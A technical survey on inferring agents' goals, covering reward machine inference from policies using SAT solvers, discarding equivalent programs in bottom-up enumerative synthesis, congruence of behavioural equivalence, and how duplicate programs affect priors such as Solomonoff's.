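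The robot chooses its actions from its cell and its node. Since the observer can't see the node, the record instead lists the probability of each action for every cell and every sequence of events so far. Shehab and colleagues call this the prefix tree policy, because the sequences branch like a tree as they grow. If the sequence σ leads to node u, then

π(a | s, σ) = π_robot(a | s, u).

Two machines are policy-equivalent in a building if their optimal policies produce the same prefix tree policy. Machines that give the same rewards for every sequence of events are policy-equivalent, and so are machines that differ only by shaping on the nodes. For machines with a single node, this is the usual equivalence of reward functions in inverse reinforcement learning.

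The method relies on a lemma. If the robot's action probabilities in the same cell differ after two sequences of events, those sequences must lead to different nodes. If they led to the same node, the robot would be in the same cell with the same memory, so its probabilities would be the same. For example, after the event A the robot is in room A and tends to head for B. After A, B, A it may be in the same cell but tends to head for C. Shehab and colleagues call such a pair of sequences a negative example. The converse doesn't hold, because a robot may behave identically at two different nodes.

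They then turn the search into a Boolean satisfiability (SAT) problem, in which a solver looks for true-or-false values that meet a list of constraints. Each variable is true if event k leads from node i to node j, which makes 64 variables for four nodes and four events. Every event must lead from every node to exactly one node, and the two sequences in each negative example must end at different nodes. To trace a sequence, the program writes the arrows for each event as a matrix of 0s and 1s and applies the matrices in order to a vector that marks the start. The result has a single 1 at the final node, so the 1s for the two sequences must be in different places.

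For tasks in which the time spent at each stage doesn't matter, an optional constraint requires that if an event leads into a node, repeating that event leaves the machine there. The sequences AAAB and AB are then interchangeable, and most negative examples become redundant. In the patrol task, this constraint cut the number of negative examples from 168,341 to 7,264 and the solver's time from about 7 seconds to 0.8.

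The solver starts with one node and adds another whenever the constraints are impossible to meet, so the first solution has the fewest nodes. This solution contains only the arrows, so ordinary inverse reinforcement learning on the combined states then finds rewards that depend only on the node and the event and make the observed policy optimal.

### How long the histories must be

The observer can record sequences only up to some length, called the depth, and the robot might start behaving differently just beyond that depth. Shehab and colleagues prove that a depth of |S| × u_max² is always enough, where |S| is the number of states in the environment and u_max is an upper limit on the number of nodes.

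The proof runs the true machine and the recovered one side by side on the same history. At any moment, the situation consists of the robot's cell and each machine's current node, so there are at most |S| × u_max² situations. A longer history must visit one of them twice. Cutting out the stretch between the two visits gives a shorter history that ends in the same situation. So if the recovered machine wrongly sends two long histories to the same node, it does the same with two short ones, and a negative example within the bound would already have excluded it. *Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories* (Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay, 2026) obtains the same bound when the observer doesn't know which event each state produces.

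For the patrol, with 16 cells and four nodes, the bound is 16 × 4² = 256, but a depth of 6 was enough. Shehab and colleagues used the solver to list every solution at that depth. It found six, all renamings of the true machine.

The observer can also use the list of solutions to decide when to stop. The true machine meets the constraints at every depth, so it is always on the list if the limit on nodes is high enough. If all the machines on the list are policy-equivalent to one another, they are also policy-equivalent to the true one, and longer histories can't provide more information.

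The depth required also depends on the building. When Shehab and colleagues put a hallway between the rooms, the shortest sequence to node 3 grew from three events to five, and they recovered the machine from a record of depth 9. They also tested a robot that had to stack three blocks in three arrangements in a set order. The blocks have 60 possible arrangements, so with three nodes the bound is 540. At depth 9 the solver found two machines, which again differed only in the names of their nodes.

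### When success and failure share a node

The method did less well on another block task. The robot had to produce arrangement a and then arrangement b without passing through a forbidden arrangement, d. If it succeeded, it earned a reward of 1 on every step from then on. If it passed through d, it earned 0.2 immediately and nothing afterwards. The true reward machine has four nodes, including one for success and one for failure.

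At depth 8 with a limit of four nodes, the solver found more than 1,000 sets of arrows that fitted. With a limit of three nodes, it found a smaller machine that also fitted.

Once the robot reaches a final node, it earns a fixed reward per step whatever it does, 1 at one node and 0 at the other. With a bonus for randomness, it therefore chooses uniformly among its actions at both, and no negative example separates the two nodes. In a four-node machine, any later event may lead from either final node to either final node. Even four events give eight arrows with two possible ends each, or 256 combinations, although the rule about repeated events excludes some.

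Longer records would not solve this problem, as shaping shows. Suppose the discount is 0.9, as in these experiments, and the success node gets a potential of 10. Every step spent there then earns 1 + 0.9 × 10 − 10 = 0, and the step into it earns 9 more than before. Both final nodes now give 0 for ever, so minimization merges them, and the machine no longer records whether the robot succeeded. The resulting three-node machine gives a large reward for completing the task, 0.2 for passing through d, and nothing afterwards. Its optimal policy is the same as the true machine's at any depth, so the robot still tries to avoid d.

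That record could matter if the environment changed. Suppose someone installs a switch that ends the episode. Ignoring the bonus for randomness, a robot with the true goal should avoid the switch after succeeding, because every further step earns 1, but it loses no reward by ending the episode after failing. Under the three-node machine, it loses no reward in either case. The trapdoor in the corridor caused the same problem, because potentials must be 0 wherever an episode ends.

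The smallest machine that fits the behaviour may therefore omit a distinction that the true goal contains. A search for the fewest nodes drops any distinction that the data do not require, so a distinction's absence from the result is not evidence that the true goal lacks it. Whether simpler goals are more probable a priori is a separate question.

The minimum number of nodes also depends on the definition of a reward machine. In *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (2026), the reward depends on the two nodes that a transition connects, not directly on the event. This rules out the three-node machine, because b and d can't lead from the same node to the same final node with different rewards. The definition also includes an accepting node for success and a rejecting node for irreversible failure. A grammar built on this definition would preserve the distinction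 that the smaller machine loses, but some goals would need more nodes.

Small machines can also be a poor choice for agents that see only part of their surroundings. *Inferring Reward Machines and Transition Machines from Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2025) credits this finding to work from 2019. Suppose a robot earns a reward for opening a box, and the key is in either room A or room C. A node that records where the robot saw the key doesn't change the reward for any sequence of events, so minimization removes it. But a robot with no other memory would then forget where to go. *Learning Reward Machines* (2021) therefore uses the agent's experience of the environment to look for a machine that splits the task into parts the agent can solve without further memory.

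The lemma assumes that the node is the robot's only memory. If the robot in this example separately remembers where it saw the key, it will act differently in the same cell after different histories, and the solver will add nodes to account for this. Those extra nodes describe what the robot knows, but an observer inferring its goal could easily mistake them for part of what it wants.

### Recorded behaviour instead of exact probabilities

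The sufficient-depth theorem assumes that the observer knows the exact action probabilities. In a finite record, the frequencies after two sequences will usually differ a little by chance even if both lead to the same node, and a single false negative example can force the solver to add a node. The published version of the work, *Learning Reward Machines from Partially Observed Policies* (Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay, 2025), extends the method to finite records. It uses confidence bounds to decide which differences are large enough to count, and it replaces SAT with MAX-SAT, which can leave some constraints unsatisfied, so the solver can discard negative examples that are probably wrong.

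If each comparison has a false-alarm rate of 0.001, then 10,000 comparisons between sequences that really share a node would produce about ten incorrect negative examples. A stricter threshold would produce fewer but would also miss more real differences, and the solver might then merge nodes that are separate in the true machine.

Shehab and colleagues tried the method on a robot arm with continuous positions and on 200 recorded trajectories of thirsty mice in a labyrinth, each 22 steps long. With a probability threshold of 0.001 and a limit of two nodes, the method found a single machine for the mouse data. The mice head for the water port at the first node. After drinking, they move to the second node, where they explore the maze or go home. This agrees with earlier studies of the same behaviour. But the two-node limit ruled out any machine with separate nodes for exploring and going home,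 so the result can't show whether the mice treat them as separate stages.

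## Discarding equivalent programs during the search

Canonical forms let an observer compare goal programs that already exist, but it takes less computation to avoid building most of the duplicates. A search can do this without rewrite rules by running each new program on a set of inputs and discarding it if an earlier program gave the same outputs. *Just-in-Time Learning for Bottom-Up Enumerative Synthesis* (Barke, Peleg and Polikarpova, 2020) traces the method to two program-writing tools from 2013, Transit and Escher.

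### Building programs from smaller ones

The search is called bottom-up enumeration, and it works as follows:

1. Start with the grammar's basic terms.
2. Run each new program on every input and store its list of outputs as a key.
3. If an earlier program has the same key, discard the newcomer. Otherwise add it to a bank of kept programs.
4. Combine programs from the bank with each of the grammar's operations, smallest combinations first, and return to step 2.

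Two programs with the same key are observationally equivalent, which means only that they agree on these inputs.

When the search compares goal programs, the inputs should include every move the agent could have made, not just the moves it did make. For an ordinary program, such as one that reformats dates, the user can supply the correct output for each example. A record of behaviour contains no rewards, so the observer has to judge a goal by the behaviour it predicts, which depends partly on the rewards it gives to moves the agent didn't make. On a straight walk to the coin, programs A and G both give 0, 0 and 1, but a noisy agent would bump the wall far less often under G. If the inputs were only the three moves of that walk, the search would merge A and G.

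In the corridor there are six such moves. Suppose the grammar has three conditions, `coin`, `cell 4` and `bump`, for reaching the coin, reaching cell 4 and bumping the wall, and the operations "not", "and" and "or". A goal program gives a reward of 1 when its condition is true. These are some of the first keys:

| Condition | Bump | 1 to 2 | 2 to 1 | 2 to 3 | 3 to 2 | 3 to coin | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
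| `coin` | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | Kept |
| `cell 4` | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | Discarded |
| `bump` | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Kept |
| `not coin` | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | Kept |
| `coin and coin` | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | Discarded |
| `coin or bump` | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | Kept |

After one round of combining, the bank holds six programs. In the second round, the search builds 68 candidates from them, whereas a search that discarded nothing would build 1,155. Two of the 68 have new keys, which brings the bank to eight programs. No more keys are possible, because these conditions distinguish only three kinds of move (bumping the wall, reaching the coin and everything else), which allows 2³ = 8 keys. Without discarding equivalent programs, a third round would bring the total to about 2.8 million texts.

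### Why no fitting goal is lost

*Eco Search* (Matricon, Fijalkow and Lagarde, 2026) gives a short proof by induction that the search loses no solutions. The claim is that if the grammar contains a program P that fits the behaviour, the bank will eventually hold a program with P's key that is no larger than P.

If P is a basic term, the search either keeps it or already has a term with the same key. Otherwise, P combines smaller programs Q and R. If the claim holds for Q and R, the bank contains programs Q′ and R′ that have the same keys and are no larger. The search combines Q′ and R′ in the same way. The output of an operation such as "and" on each input depends only on its parts' outputs on that input, so the result has the same key as P. The search keeps this result unless the bank already contains a program with that key. Either way, the claim holds for P.

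If the key covers everything that the goal's fit depends on, the kept program fits exactly as well as P, so discarding P loses only its wording.

The search must only compare programs that can fill the same kind of slot in the grammar. A condition that is true at the coin and a reward of 1 at the coin may both have the key 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, but only the condition can follow "not".

"Smaller" can refer to any measure that adds up over a program's parts. If each grammar rule has a probability, the measure can be the negative logarithm of the program's probability, as in Matricon and colleagues' experiments. The search then builds the most probable programs first, so it keeps the most probable program from each class.

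A search can miss programs if it discards an equivalent program too early. Heap Search, an older algorithm, takes a program from a queue and generates successors by replacing one of its parts with the next part in order. Suppose the grammar has the numbers 1 and 2 and addition. The program 1 + 1 has the same output as 2, so the search may discard it as a duplicate. But 2 + 1 and 1 + 2 can only be generated from 1 + 1, so if the search discards 1 + 1 before generating its successors, it never finds a program that outputs 3. Ameen and Lelis pointed this out in 2023. Matricon and colleagues' version of Heap Search generates the successors of 1 + 1 before removing it.

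*Towards Bottom-Up Enumeration in miniKanren via Pruning and Memoization* (Kudasov, 2026) describes another mistake, in program searches written in miniKanren, a small logic programming language. Such a search calls itself to find the parts of a program. If all these calls share one table of keys, the search reports x as a whole program and then rejects x as a part because its key is already in the table, so it can never build x × x. Kudasov's solution is to store the kept programs in a single bank and draw from it whenever the search needs a part.

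### How much discarding saves

In an example from Barke and colleagues, the search must find a program that deletes angle brackets from text. The grammar has four basic terms, plus operations for joining strings and replacing one piece of text with another. Discarding duplicates cuts the bank from 80 programs to 15 after one layer of operations, but the bank still grows to 1,023 programs at two layers and about 30 million at three. The solution is at the third layer, and the search fails to find it in 20 minutes.

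When the search builds programs in order of length instead of number of layers, it needs at most 2,048 programs and finds the same solution in one second. Both searches discard duplicates, so the improvement comes entirely from the order.

Kudasov's arithmetic grammar combines x, 0 and 1 using plus and times, and the inputs are x = 2, 3 and 4. Kudasov estimates that depth 3 has several thousand terms but only a few dozen distinct behaviours, though a later passage speaks of thousands of behaviours at that depth. A direct count gives 885 terms and 29 behaviours with up to two layers of operations, and 1,566,453 terms and at most 870 behaviours with up to three. The estimate is rough, but it understates the saving at three layers.

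Kudasov's results also show that the search order strongly affects which program text survives. One version of the search explores long chains of multiplication first and reaches (1 + x)⁴ only after 243,157 other programs. For (1 + x)³, it returns a term eight layers deep, while a version that prefers shallow programs returns the obvious product. Building short goals first should therefore make the surviving ones easier for an observer to read.

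Matricon and colleagues used discarding in all their tests on programming tasks, so those tests don't show directly how much it helps. Their closest comparison is with Heap Search, which has to build and extend redundant programs before removing them. Heap Search solved an average of 76.4 out of 205 text-editing tasks, and Eco Search solved 129.6, but the algorithms also differ in other ways, so we can't attribute the whole gap to discarding.

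Discarding equivalent goal programs should save less work when the programs return numbers instead of true or false. Goals that differ only in the size of a reward have different keys, so the search keeps them all. *GPU-Accelerated Synthesis of Mixed-Boolean Arithmetic* (2026), which searches for formulas that mix arithmetic with operations on bits, doesn't store outputs in a table because the range of possible outputs is too large. Its search is practical up to a size of about 16, but it can't produce formulas with numerical constants, which most goal grammars need.

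### Congruence

Using behaviour as the key would remove these scaled copies. A and C lead to the same optimal behaviour and rank all policies identically, so the search could apparently keep A and discard C.

The proof doesn't justify discarding a program whenever another produces the same behaviour. It relies on congruence, as an e-graph does, which means that combining equivalent parts in the same way must give equivalent wholes. Equality of outputs is a congruence because each operation depends only on its parts' outputs, but equality of behaviour is not a congruence.

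Suppose the grammar can add two reward functions, and one of its terms is a penalty of 1.5 for entering cell 3. Under A plus the penalty, walking straight to the coin returns 0.9 × (−1.5) + 0.81 × 1 = −0.54, so the agent should stay in cells 1 and 2, where it gets 0. Under C plus the penalty, the same walk returns −1.35 + 1.62 = 0.27, so the agent should walk to the coin. A and C are therefore equivalent alone, but not when the same penalty is added to both.

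A search that had discarded C would never build C with the charge of 1.5. It might still find the same behaviour if the grammar also had a charge of 0.75, because A with a charge of 0.75 is exactly half of C with a charge of 1.5. If 1.5 is the only charge available, the search could miss the behaviour.

Programs that differ only by potential shaping, such as A and D, still differ only by that shaping when the same term is added to both. With the charge added, the straight walk returns −0.54 under both. But a threshold can break the equivalence. The operation "give 1 if the reward is positive, and otherwise 0" leaves A unchanged. D's rewards on the walk are 0.9, 0.8 and −1, so the thresholded D gives 1 for each of the first two moves and nothing for the coin. Under this program, the agent should walk back and forth between cells 2 and 3 for ever, which returns about 5.74, compared with 1.9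 for walking straight to the coin.

Conditions cause a similar problem. If D's rewards count only while the agent holds a key, the agent can collect the early reward while holding the key, then drop the key before the deduction that would offset it.

A search may merge parts of programs only if their outputs agree. It can merge whole goal programs that produce the same behaviour, because it won't build anything more from them. In practice, the search needs two tables, one for everything in the bank and another for finished goals.

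The exception is a grammar whose only operations on rewards are adding them and multiplying them by positive constants. There, the search can merge parts that differ only by shaping. It can use the canonical reward tables as keys, provided it doesn't rescale them, because the table for a sum is the sum of the tables. Rescaled tables don't add in this way, since rescaling gives A and C the same table.

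The older definition of observational equivalence guaranteed congruence. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Bottom-Up Synthesis for Programs with Local Variables*, trace the term to Hennessy and Milner's 1980 work on concurrent programs, where two terms are equivalent if they are interchangeable in every observable context. Program search compares only outputs on examples, so congruence depends on how the grammar's operations work.

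### Goals that refer to later steps

For a goal such as "eventually reach the coin", it might seem enough to record whether the goal is true of each history as a whole. But this key isn't a congruence either. Take a history of three steps in which the agent reaches the coin at step 2 and never finds the key:

| Formula | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| `coin` | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| `key` | 0 | 0 | 0 |
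| `eventually coin` | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| `eventually key` | 0 | 0 | 0 |

To avoid discarding formulas it still needs, the search must compare their values at every step of a history, not just at step 1. A formula is true of the whole history if it is true at step 1, and `coin` and `key` are both false there. But `eventually coin` and `eventually key` have different values at step 1. If the search had discarded `coin` as a duplicate of `key`, it could not have built `eventually coin`.

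*LTLf Learning Meets Boolean Set Cover* (Bathie, Fijalkow and colleagues, 2025) uses such keys to learn temporal formulas from traces, which are recorded histories. The search looks for a short formula that is true of all the positive traces it is given and none of the negative ones. An observer trying to infer an agent's goal could use the agent's histories as positive traces and random play as negative ones, much as GRACE contrasts an expert's states with others.

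Computing the keys is fast. For example, the computer gets the key for "`coin` at the next step" by shifting the key for `coin` one place to the left, from 010 to 100. In 2024, Valizadeh, Fijalkow and Berger combined bottom-up enumeration, such keys and discarding in an algorithm for graphics processors.

Memory is a bigger problem, because with 100 traces of 50 steps each, every key takes 5,000 bits. Longer traces also give formulas more chances to differ, so the search discards fewer of them. Bathie and colleagues report that the growth in the number of formulas makes it hard to search much beyond size 8.

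The tool Bolt lists the temporal formulas up to some size, then restricts the grammar to combining them with "and" and "or". The value of such a combination at step 1 depends only on the values of its parts at step 1, so those values are now a safe key, and the key shrinks from 5,000 bits to 100. On 780 tasks, merging formulas with the same key reduced their number by a factor of 3.54 on average, with a range of 1.09 to 48.22. However, Bolt can no longer find a goal that needs a temporal operator around one of the larger combinations.

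Bolt was more than 100 times faster than earlier tools on over 70% of the benchmarks, and its formulas were as short as theirs or shorter in 98% of cases. Most of the speedup comes from a fast method for combining the stored formulas, which the smaller keys make possible.

### Programs with loops

Some parts of a program have no output until the rest of the program runs. Suppose a goal loops over the objects an agent has collected and adds up their values. The instruction "add this object's value to the total" uses two local variables, the object and the total so far, which exist only inside the loop. The search can't run this instruction alone on the recorded inputs, so it can't give the instruction a key.

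Li and colleagues describe a circular dependency. To compute the key, the search needs the values that the local variables will take, but those values depend on which instruction is in the loop. They solve this by evaluating all the programs in a size-limited grammar together. During this evaluation, the search collects every combination of values that the local variables can reach and uses the outputs on all of these combinations as the key.

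In one of their examples, a loop goes through the list 1, 2, 4 with a total that starts at 0. The instruction "total + item" produces totals of 1, 3 and 7. So does "2 × total + 1", which ignores the items. The outputs match at all three steps, so the search merges the two instructions for this list. With the list 1, 2, 5 they would end at 8 and 7, so a search that also recorded results for that list would keep both.

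A related difficulty arises with programs that change their variables as they run, such as a goal that updates a lap count halfway through. Johnson and colleagues note that part of such a program may start from values that never appear among the whole program's inputs, so there is no easy way to test that part for observational equivalence. They leave this as an open problem.

### Keys found by planning

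Using behaviour as the key also takes a lot of memory and computation. The patrol building from the section on reward machines has 64 combined states. If the robot has four actions in each, the output key lists 256 rewards. The search can compute the key for a sum from its parts' keys with 256 additions.

To find the optimal behaviour, the observer has to plan. A standard method starts with a guess at the value of every state and repeatedly improves these guesses by looking one action ahead. Each pass examines all 256 combinations of state and action. At a discount of 0.9, a pass removes at least a tenth of the remaining error, so reducing the error a thousandfold can take 66 passes, or 16,896 calculations, for one program in one building. Ten test buildings would take ten times as many.

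The planner also has to start again for every combination, because behaviour isn't a congruence. The best policies for A and the charge don't determine the best policy for their sum. Output keys avoid this problem, and over millions of candidates that matters much more than how much computation any single key takes.

A sensible search compares parts of goal programs by their outputs, discards the duplicates, and runs a planner only on the complete goals that remain. If the observer needs only the ranking of policies in one small environment, a canonical table provides it without planning.

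Even then, planning keys can cause the observer to miss duplicates. If two routes to the coin are equally short, a rounding error may lead a planner to choose the left one under A and the right one under C. The key should therefore list all the optimal actions in each state, with a small tolerance for ties.

### When new data arrive

The corridor search kept `coin` and discarded `cell 4`. Suppose someone then moves the coin to cell 2 and starts the agent in cell 3, and the agent goes right, to cell 4. This is evidence against "1 for reaching the coin" and in favour of "1 for reaching cell 4", but the second program is no longer in the bank. The search also never built any larger program that mentions `cell 4`.

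New inputs make the keys longer, which can split a class but can't join two. A program discarded earlier may therefore turn out not to be a duplicate. Here the new layout adds two kinds of move, reaching the coin outside cell 4 and reaching cell 4 without the coin, so each of the eight classes splits into four, making 32.

The simplest remedy is to restart the search with the old and new inputs together. Johnson and colleagues describe this cycle for ordinary programs, in which a checker looks for an input on which the current candidate fails, adds it to the examples and restarts the search. Restarting recovers everything the grammar contains, up to the size limit, but repeats most of the work each time.

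The alternative is to keep whole classes of programs instead of single representatives. A version space is the set of all programs that still fit the data, usually stored compactly without listing each one. One such compact form is a tree automaton. Li and colleagues explain that each of its states stands for all the programs of one grammatical kind that give the same outputs. Its transitions record the class that results from applying an operation to other classes. An e-graph has much the same structure, but it merges programs when a rule proves them equal rather than when they agree on the data.

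In the corridor, the automaton has eight states, one for each key. It has 139 transitions: three for the basic terms, eight for "not", and 64 each for "and" and "or". One transition combines the classes of `not bump` and `coin` with "and" and leads back to the class of `coin`, since no move both reaches the coin and bumps the wall. Because of loops like this, the 139 transitions represent infinitely many programs, including all those that mention `cell 4`.

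When the coin moves, the observer can therefore recompute the classes without losing a program. But the new automaton takes more space, with 32 states and 2,083 transitions, while a restarted search would keep only 32 programs. The transitions record combinations that an ordinary bottom-up search also tries, including those it discards because their key is already taken.

*Presynthesis* (2026) does some of this work before any data arrive. It builds a tree automaton whose states describe outputs abstractly instead of giving exact values, and proves that the automaton can represent the run of any program in its grammar on any input. New data therefore don't require a new automaton, but the abstract descriptions can group programs whose exact outputs differ.

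Restarting is probably better for a small grammar, because it is simple and hard to get wrong. Storing classes makes more sense if enumeration takes days or the observer expects to move the coin many times.

### A search that keeps one goal per niche

Davidson and colleagues also keep a limited collection of goal programs, but for a different purpose. They asked people to invent single-player games in a simulation of a child's bedroom full of toys, and wrote 98 of the games as programs. Each program has preferences, which describe how to play, and rules for scoring. Conditions in the programs can refer to time, with words such as "once", "then" and "until". In a typical game, the player throws balls into a bin and scores a point for each one that lands in it.

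The games share many parts. The five most common structures make up 47.5% of all occurrences, although half of the 126 structures appear only once. A bottom-up search exploits this kind of repetition by building a part once and reusing it.

Davidson and colleagues instead generate new games by evolution. Their program picks a game from an archive, changes it at random, and scores the result on 89 features. It learned how much weight to give each feature by comparing people's games with randomly damaged copies. One feature records whether any expressions are redundant, so a game that contains "coin and coin" can score lower.

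The archive is divided into niches by broad characteristics of the games, and each niche holds one game. A new game enters if its niche is empty or it scores higher than the game already there. The procedure doesn't test whether two games are equivalent, so two wordings of the same game could survive in different niches, and a higher-scoring game could replace a game that has a different goal. Davidson and colleagues found substantial functional differences between the generated games and the human games in the same niches.

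This approach suits the aim of producing varied games that resemble human ones. Human raters saw no significant difference between people's games and generated games from the same niches. The approach would not suit an observer who wants to know which goal an agent has, because the search could discard the true goal in favour of another program in the same niche.

Comparing scores also misses some redundancy. One generated game multiplies the number of successes by 0.4 for no apparent reason. If nothing else adds to the score, removing the multiplier wouldn't change the ranking of the different ways to play. A search that compares outputs would still keep both versions because their non-zero scores differ, and the observer would have to merge them after the search.

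## How duplicates change the probability given to a goal

An observer who assigns probabilities to goal programs needs a prior, which is the probability of each program before the observer sees any behaviour. If a search discards duplicate programs along with their share of the prior, some goals become less probable even though the observer has learned nothing new about the agent.

### Priors over programs

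Most priors over programs give short programs higher probability. A probabilistic grammar gives each rule a probability, and a program's probability is the product of the probabilities of the rules used to build it. If the rule for `not` has probability 0.5 and the rule for `coin` has probability 0.1, then the program `coin` has probability 0.1 and `not coin` has probability 0.05. Another common prior gives a program of n bits a weight of 2⁻ⁿ, so each extra bit halves the weight.

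The penalty for length can be steeper or gentler. *Inducing Probabilistic Programs by Bayesian Program Merging* (2011) uses a weight of e^(−α × size), where a larger α penalises length more. *CURI* (2020), a benchmark for concept learning, multiplies the weight by e^(−0.2), or about 0.82, for each symbol. The paper cites evidence that people find longer Boolean concepts harder to learn.

All these priors give weight to texts, so a goal's weight is the sum of the weights of all its texts. In the grammar above, `not not coin` has a quarter of the weight of `coin`, the version with four `not`s has a sixteenth, and so on. The total is 1 + 1/4 + 1/16 + … = 4/3 of the weight of `coin` alone. With CURI's smaller penalty, adding two symbols would leave 67% of the weight, so the total would be about 3 times the weight of `coin` alone.

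Longer goals gain more weight from duplicates than shorter ones, because a double negation can go in front of any part of a program. The gains would cancel if every goal gained the same factor. A conjunction of four conditions has seven parts, counting the result of each "and", so double negations multiply its weight by (4/3)⁷, or about 7.5. The conditions can be ordered and bracketed in 120 ways, which multiplies the weight by another 120, the same effect as making the program 6.9 bits shorter. Together, these duplicates multiply the weight by about 900.

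If a search keeps only one text per goal and counts only that text's weight, it removes these gains. The conjunction becomes about 670 times less probable relative to `coin`.

To avoid this, the search can add the weight of each discarded text to the representative, but it will miss some. Once it has discarded `not not coin`, it never builds the version with four `not`s, so it collects 1.25 times the weight of `coin` instead of 1.33. An equation gives the exact answer. Let w be the weight of `coin` and T the goal's total weight. Every longer text is a double negation in front of another text for the same goal, so T = w + T/4, which gives T = 4w/3. A tree automaton stores such loops, so the observer can write one equation for each class and solve them all together.

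### Adding up the texts or counting only the shortest

Adding up the texts treats the number of ways to write a goal as evidence that the goal is likely. Solomonoff's prior does this for all computer programs. Imagine a computer that tosses a coin whenever it needs the next bit of its program. The probability that it outputs x is

m(x) = sum of 2^(−length of p) over all programs p that output x.

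Adding up the probabilities of duplicates is correct if the prior describes a real process that produces texts. Chan and Cotterell (2026), in *Interactive Program Induction with Language Model Priors*, use a language model as a prior over Python programs. The model may give different probabilities to two implementations of the same function, so Chan and Cotterell group the implementations that agree on a sample of inputs and add up the probabilities in each group. A larger sample splits these groups into smaller ones, each with less probability.

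Their method was up to 22 percentage points more accurate than an agent that relied on the language model alone. But based on their controls, they attribute the gains to how the method chooses test inputs and weights its samples, so the result doesn't show that summing the probabilities of duplicate programs is better than counting only the shortest one.

The argument for counting only the shortest text is that the number of texts can depend on choices about the grammar that have nothing to do with the agent. If a designer adds `end` as a synonym for `cell 4`, the total for program F, which rewards reaching cell 4, roughly doubles. If the designer replaces the two-place "and" with an alphabetical list, "all of: bump, coin, dry, key", the 120 texts become one. *Shannon Information and Kolmogorov Complexity* calls an object simple if it has at least one short description, and adds, "We do not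 care whether the object has many descriptions".

However, the shortest text also depends on the grammar. *Neural Networks Track the Logical Complexity of Boolean Concepts* lists the shortest formulas for simple concepts in three languages. In a language with "not", "and", "or" and "nor", "both coin and key" takes three symbols and "both or neither" takes seven. In a language with "not", "or" and an operator for "exactly one of the two", "both coin and key" takes six symbols and "both or neither" takes four, so which goal is simpler depends on the language.

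An observer should probably sum the probabilities of duplicate programs if the prior comes from a language model or from a grammar fitted to real programs. If someone chose the grammar for convenience, counting only the shortest text is a better default. Calculating the result both ways is useful in either case, because a conclusion that holds under only one method depends on how the grammar is worded.

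The search method may determine whether duplicates count, even if nobody has made that choice. A search for the single most probable text ignores duplicates, because extra copies don't raise the maximum. *Bayesian Synthesis of Probabilistic Programs for Automatic Data Modeling* (2019) instead draws a collection of programs from the posterior, the distribution that combines the prior with the data. This kind of sampler draws each text in proportion to its posterior weight, so the weights of duplicates add up. If the four-clause conjunction, which has 120 texts, competes with an equally long goal that has only one, and both fit the data equally well, the sampler will draw the conjunction 120/121 of the time, or about 99%. Counting only shortest texts gives 50%. To get that result from a sampler, the observer has to restrict it to normal forms.

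An observer who samples programs can also easily count the prior twice. If A has twice the weight of F, the sampler already visits A twice as often, so multiplying the visits by the weights gives odds of 4 to 1 instead of 2 to 1.

### Levin's coding theorem

For a universal computer, which can run any program, the two policies agree up to a constant factor. Let K(x) be the length of the shortest program that outputs x. The coding theorem, which Scholarpedia's *Algorithmic probability* dates to Levin's work in 1974, states that

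c₁ × 2^(−K(x)) ≤ m(x) ≤ c₂ × 2^(−K(x)),

where c₁ and c₂ depend on the computer but not on x. The left-hand inequality is easy, since the shortest program is one of the terms in the sum. The right-hand one is more surprising. A string might have seemed able to get a high total from a great many long programs alone, but the theorem implies that it must then have a short program as well.

*Lecture notes on descriptional complexity and randomness* (2021) proves this by turning probabilities into codes. The totals of all strings add up to at most 1, so each string can have its own stretch of the line from 0 to 1, about as long as its total. A binary number can identify a string by specifying an interval inside its stretch, and longer stretches need fewer digits. A decoder can reconstruct the stretches by running all programs in parallel and improving its estimates of the totals. The digits are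 then a program for this decoder that outputs the string, at most 4 bits longer than −log₂ m(x). Running the program on the universal computer takes a fixed number of extra bits to simulate the decoder.

The conjunction is a small example of this. Its 120 texts differ only in the order of the conditions, which takes 4.6 bits to specify, and the placement of the brackets, which takes 2.3. The alphabetical list specifies neither, so it can describe the same goal in 6.9 fewer bits.

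The theorem is less reassuring for goal programs. If imitating the decoder takes 100 bits, the two policies could differ by a factor of about 2¹⁰⁴, while the goals on an observer's list may differ by only a few bits. A small grammar also isn't a universal computer. *Lecture notes* shows that the number of shortest programs for any string on a universal computer stays below a fixed limit, but in the goal grammar that number keeps growing as a goal gains conditions.

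The theorem is also about finite strings, such as a list of rewards for the six moves in the corridor. A goal program computes a function over infinitely many histories, and no procedure can recognise every program that computes the same function, so the proof doesn't work for goal programs. If the programs can read a description of the environment, the observer needs a conditional version of the theorem. Vitányi (2012), in *Conditional Kolmogorov Complexity and Universal Probability*, proves one using a special definition of conditional probability, but notes that no such version exists under the classic definition.

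Long programs can also hold more of the total weight than their length suggests. *The Algorithmic Regulator* (2025) states that programs at least k bits longer than the shortest have at most a constant times 2⁻ᵏ of the weight. This can't be right in general, because a program can encode a number k and then ignore its next k bits. Those bits multiply each program's weight by 2⁻ᵏ, but there are 2ᵏ ways to fill them, so only the bits that encode k reduce the total. For k = 1,000, encoding k takes about 20 bits. Python comments have a similar effect because the computer ignores their contents.

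A constant factor matters for prediction because predictions are ratios of weights. Hutter (2005), in *Sequential Predictions based on Algorithmic Complexity*, compares Solomonoff's sum with a rule that uses only the shortest program. If the data follow a computable pattern without chance, both eventually predict correctly, although the shortest-program rule may be slow to rule out wrong continuations. If the data include chance events, the shortest-program rule can fail to converge. *Minimum Description Length Induction, Bayesianism, and Kolmogorov Complexity* argues that the shortest program is good enough in the overwhelming majority of cases, and Hutter doesn't claim that it fails on data that occur in practice. His shortest programs have to reproduce the data exactly, including any mistakes, whereas an observer inferring an agent's goal can use a noise model to account for the agent's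 mistakes.

### Evidence from human concept learning

Psychologists have tested both kinds of prior on people. Under the language-of-thought hypothesis, people represent concepts as expressions in a mental language. Models based on this hypothesis differ in how they treat multiple expressions for the same concept.

*The language of geometry* found that the length of the shortest expression for a spatial sequence was an excellent predictor of adults' memory errors. *A theory of memory for binary sequences* likewise takes the simplest expression as the mental representation. *A Rational Analysis of Rule-based Concept Learning* (Goodman, Tenenbaum and colleagues, 2008) instead uses Bayesian inference over a whole grammar of rules, and its predictions agree well with human judgments, both on average and for individuals.

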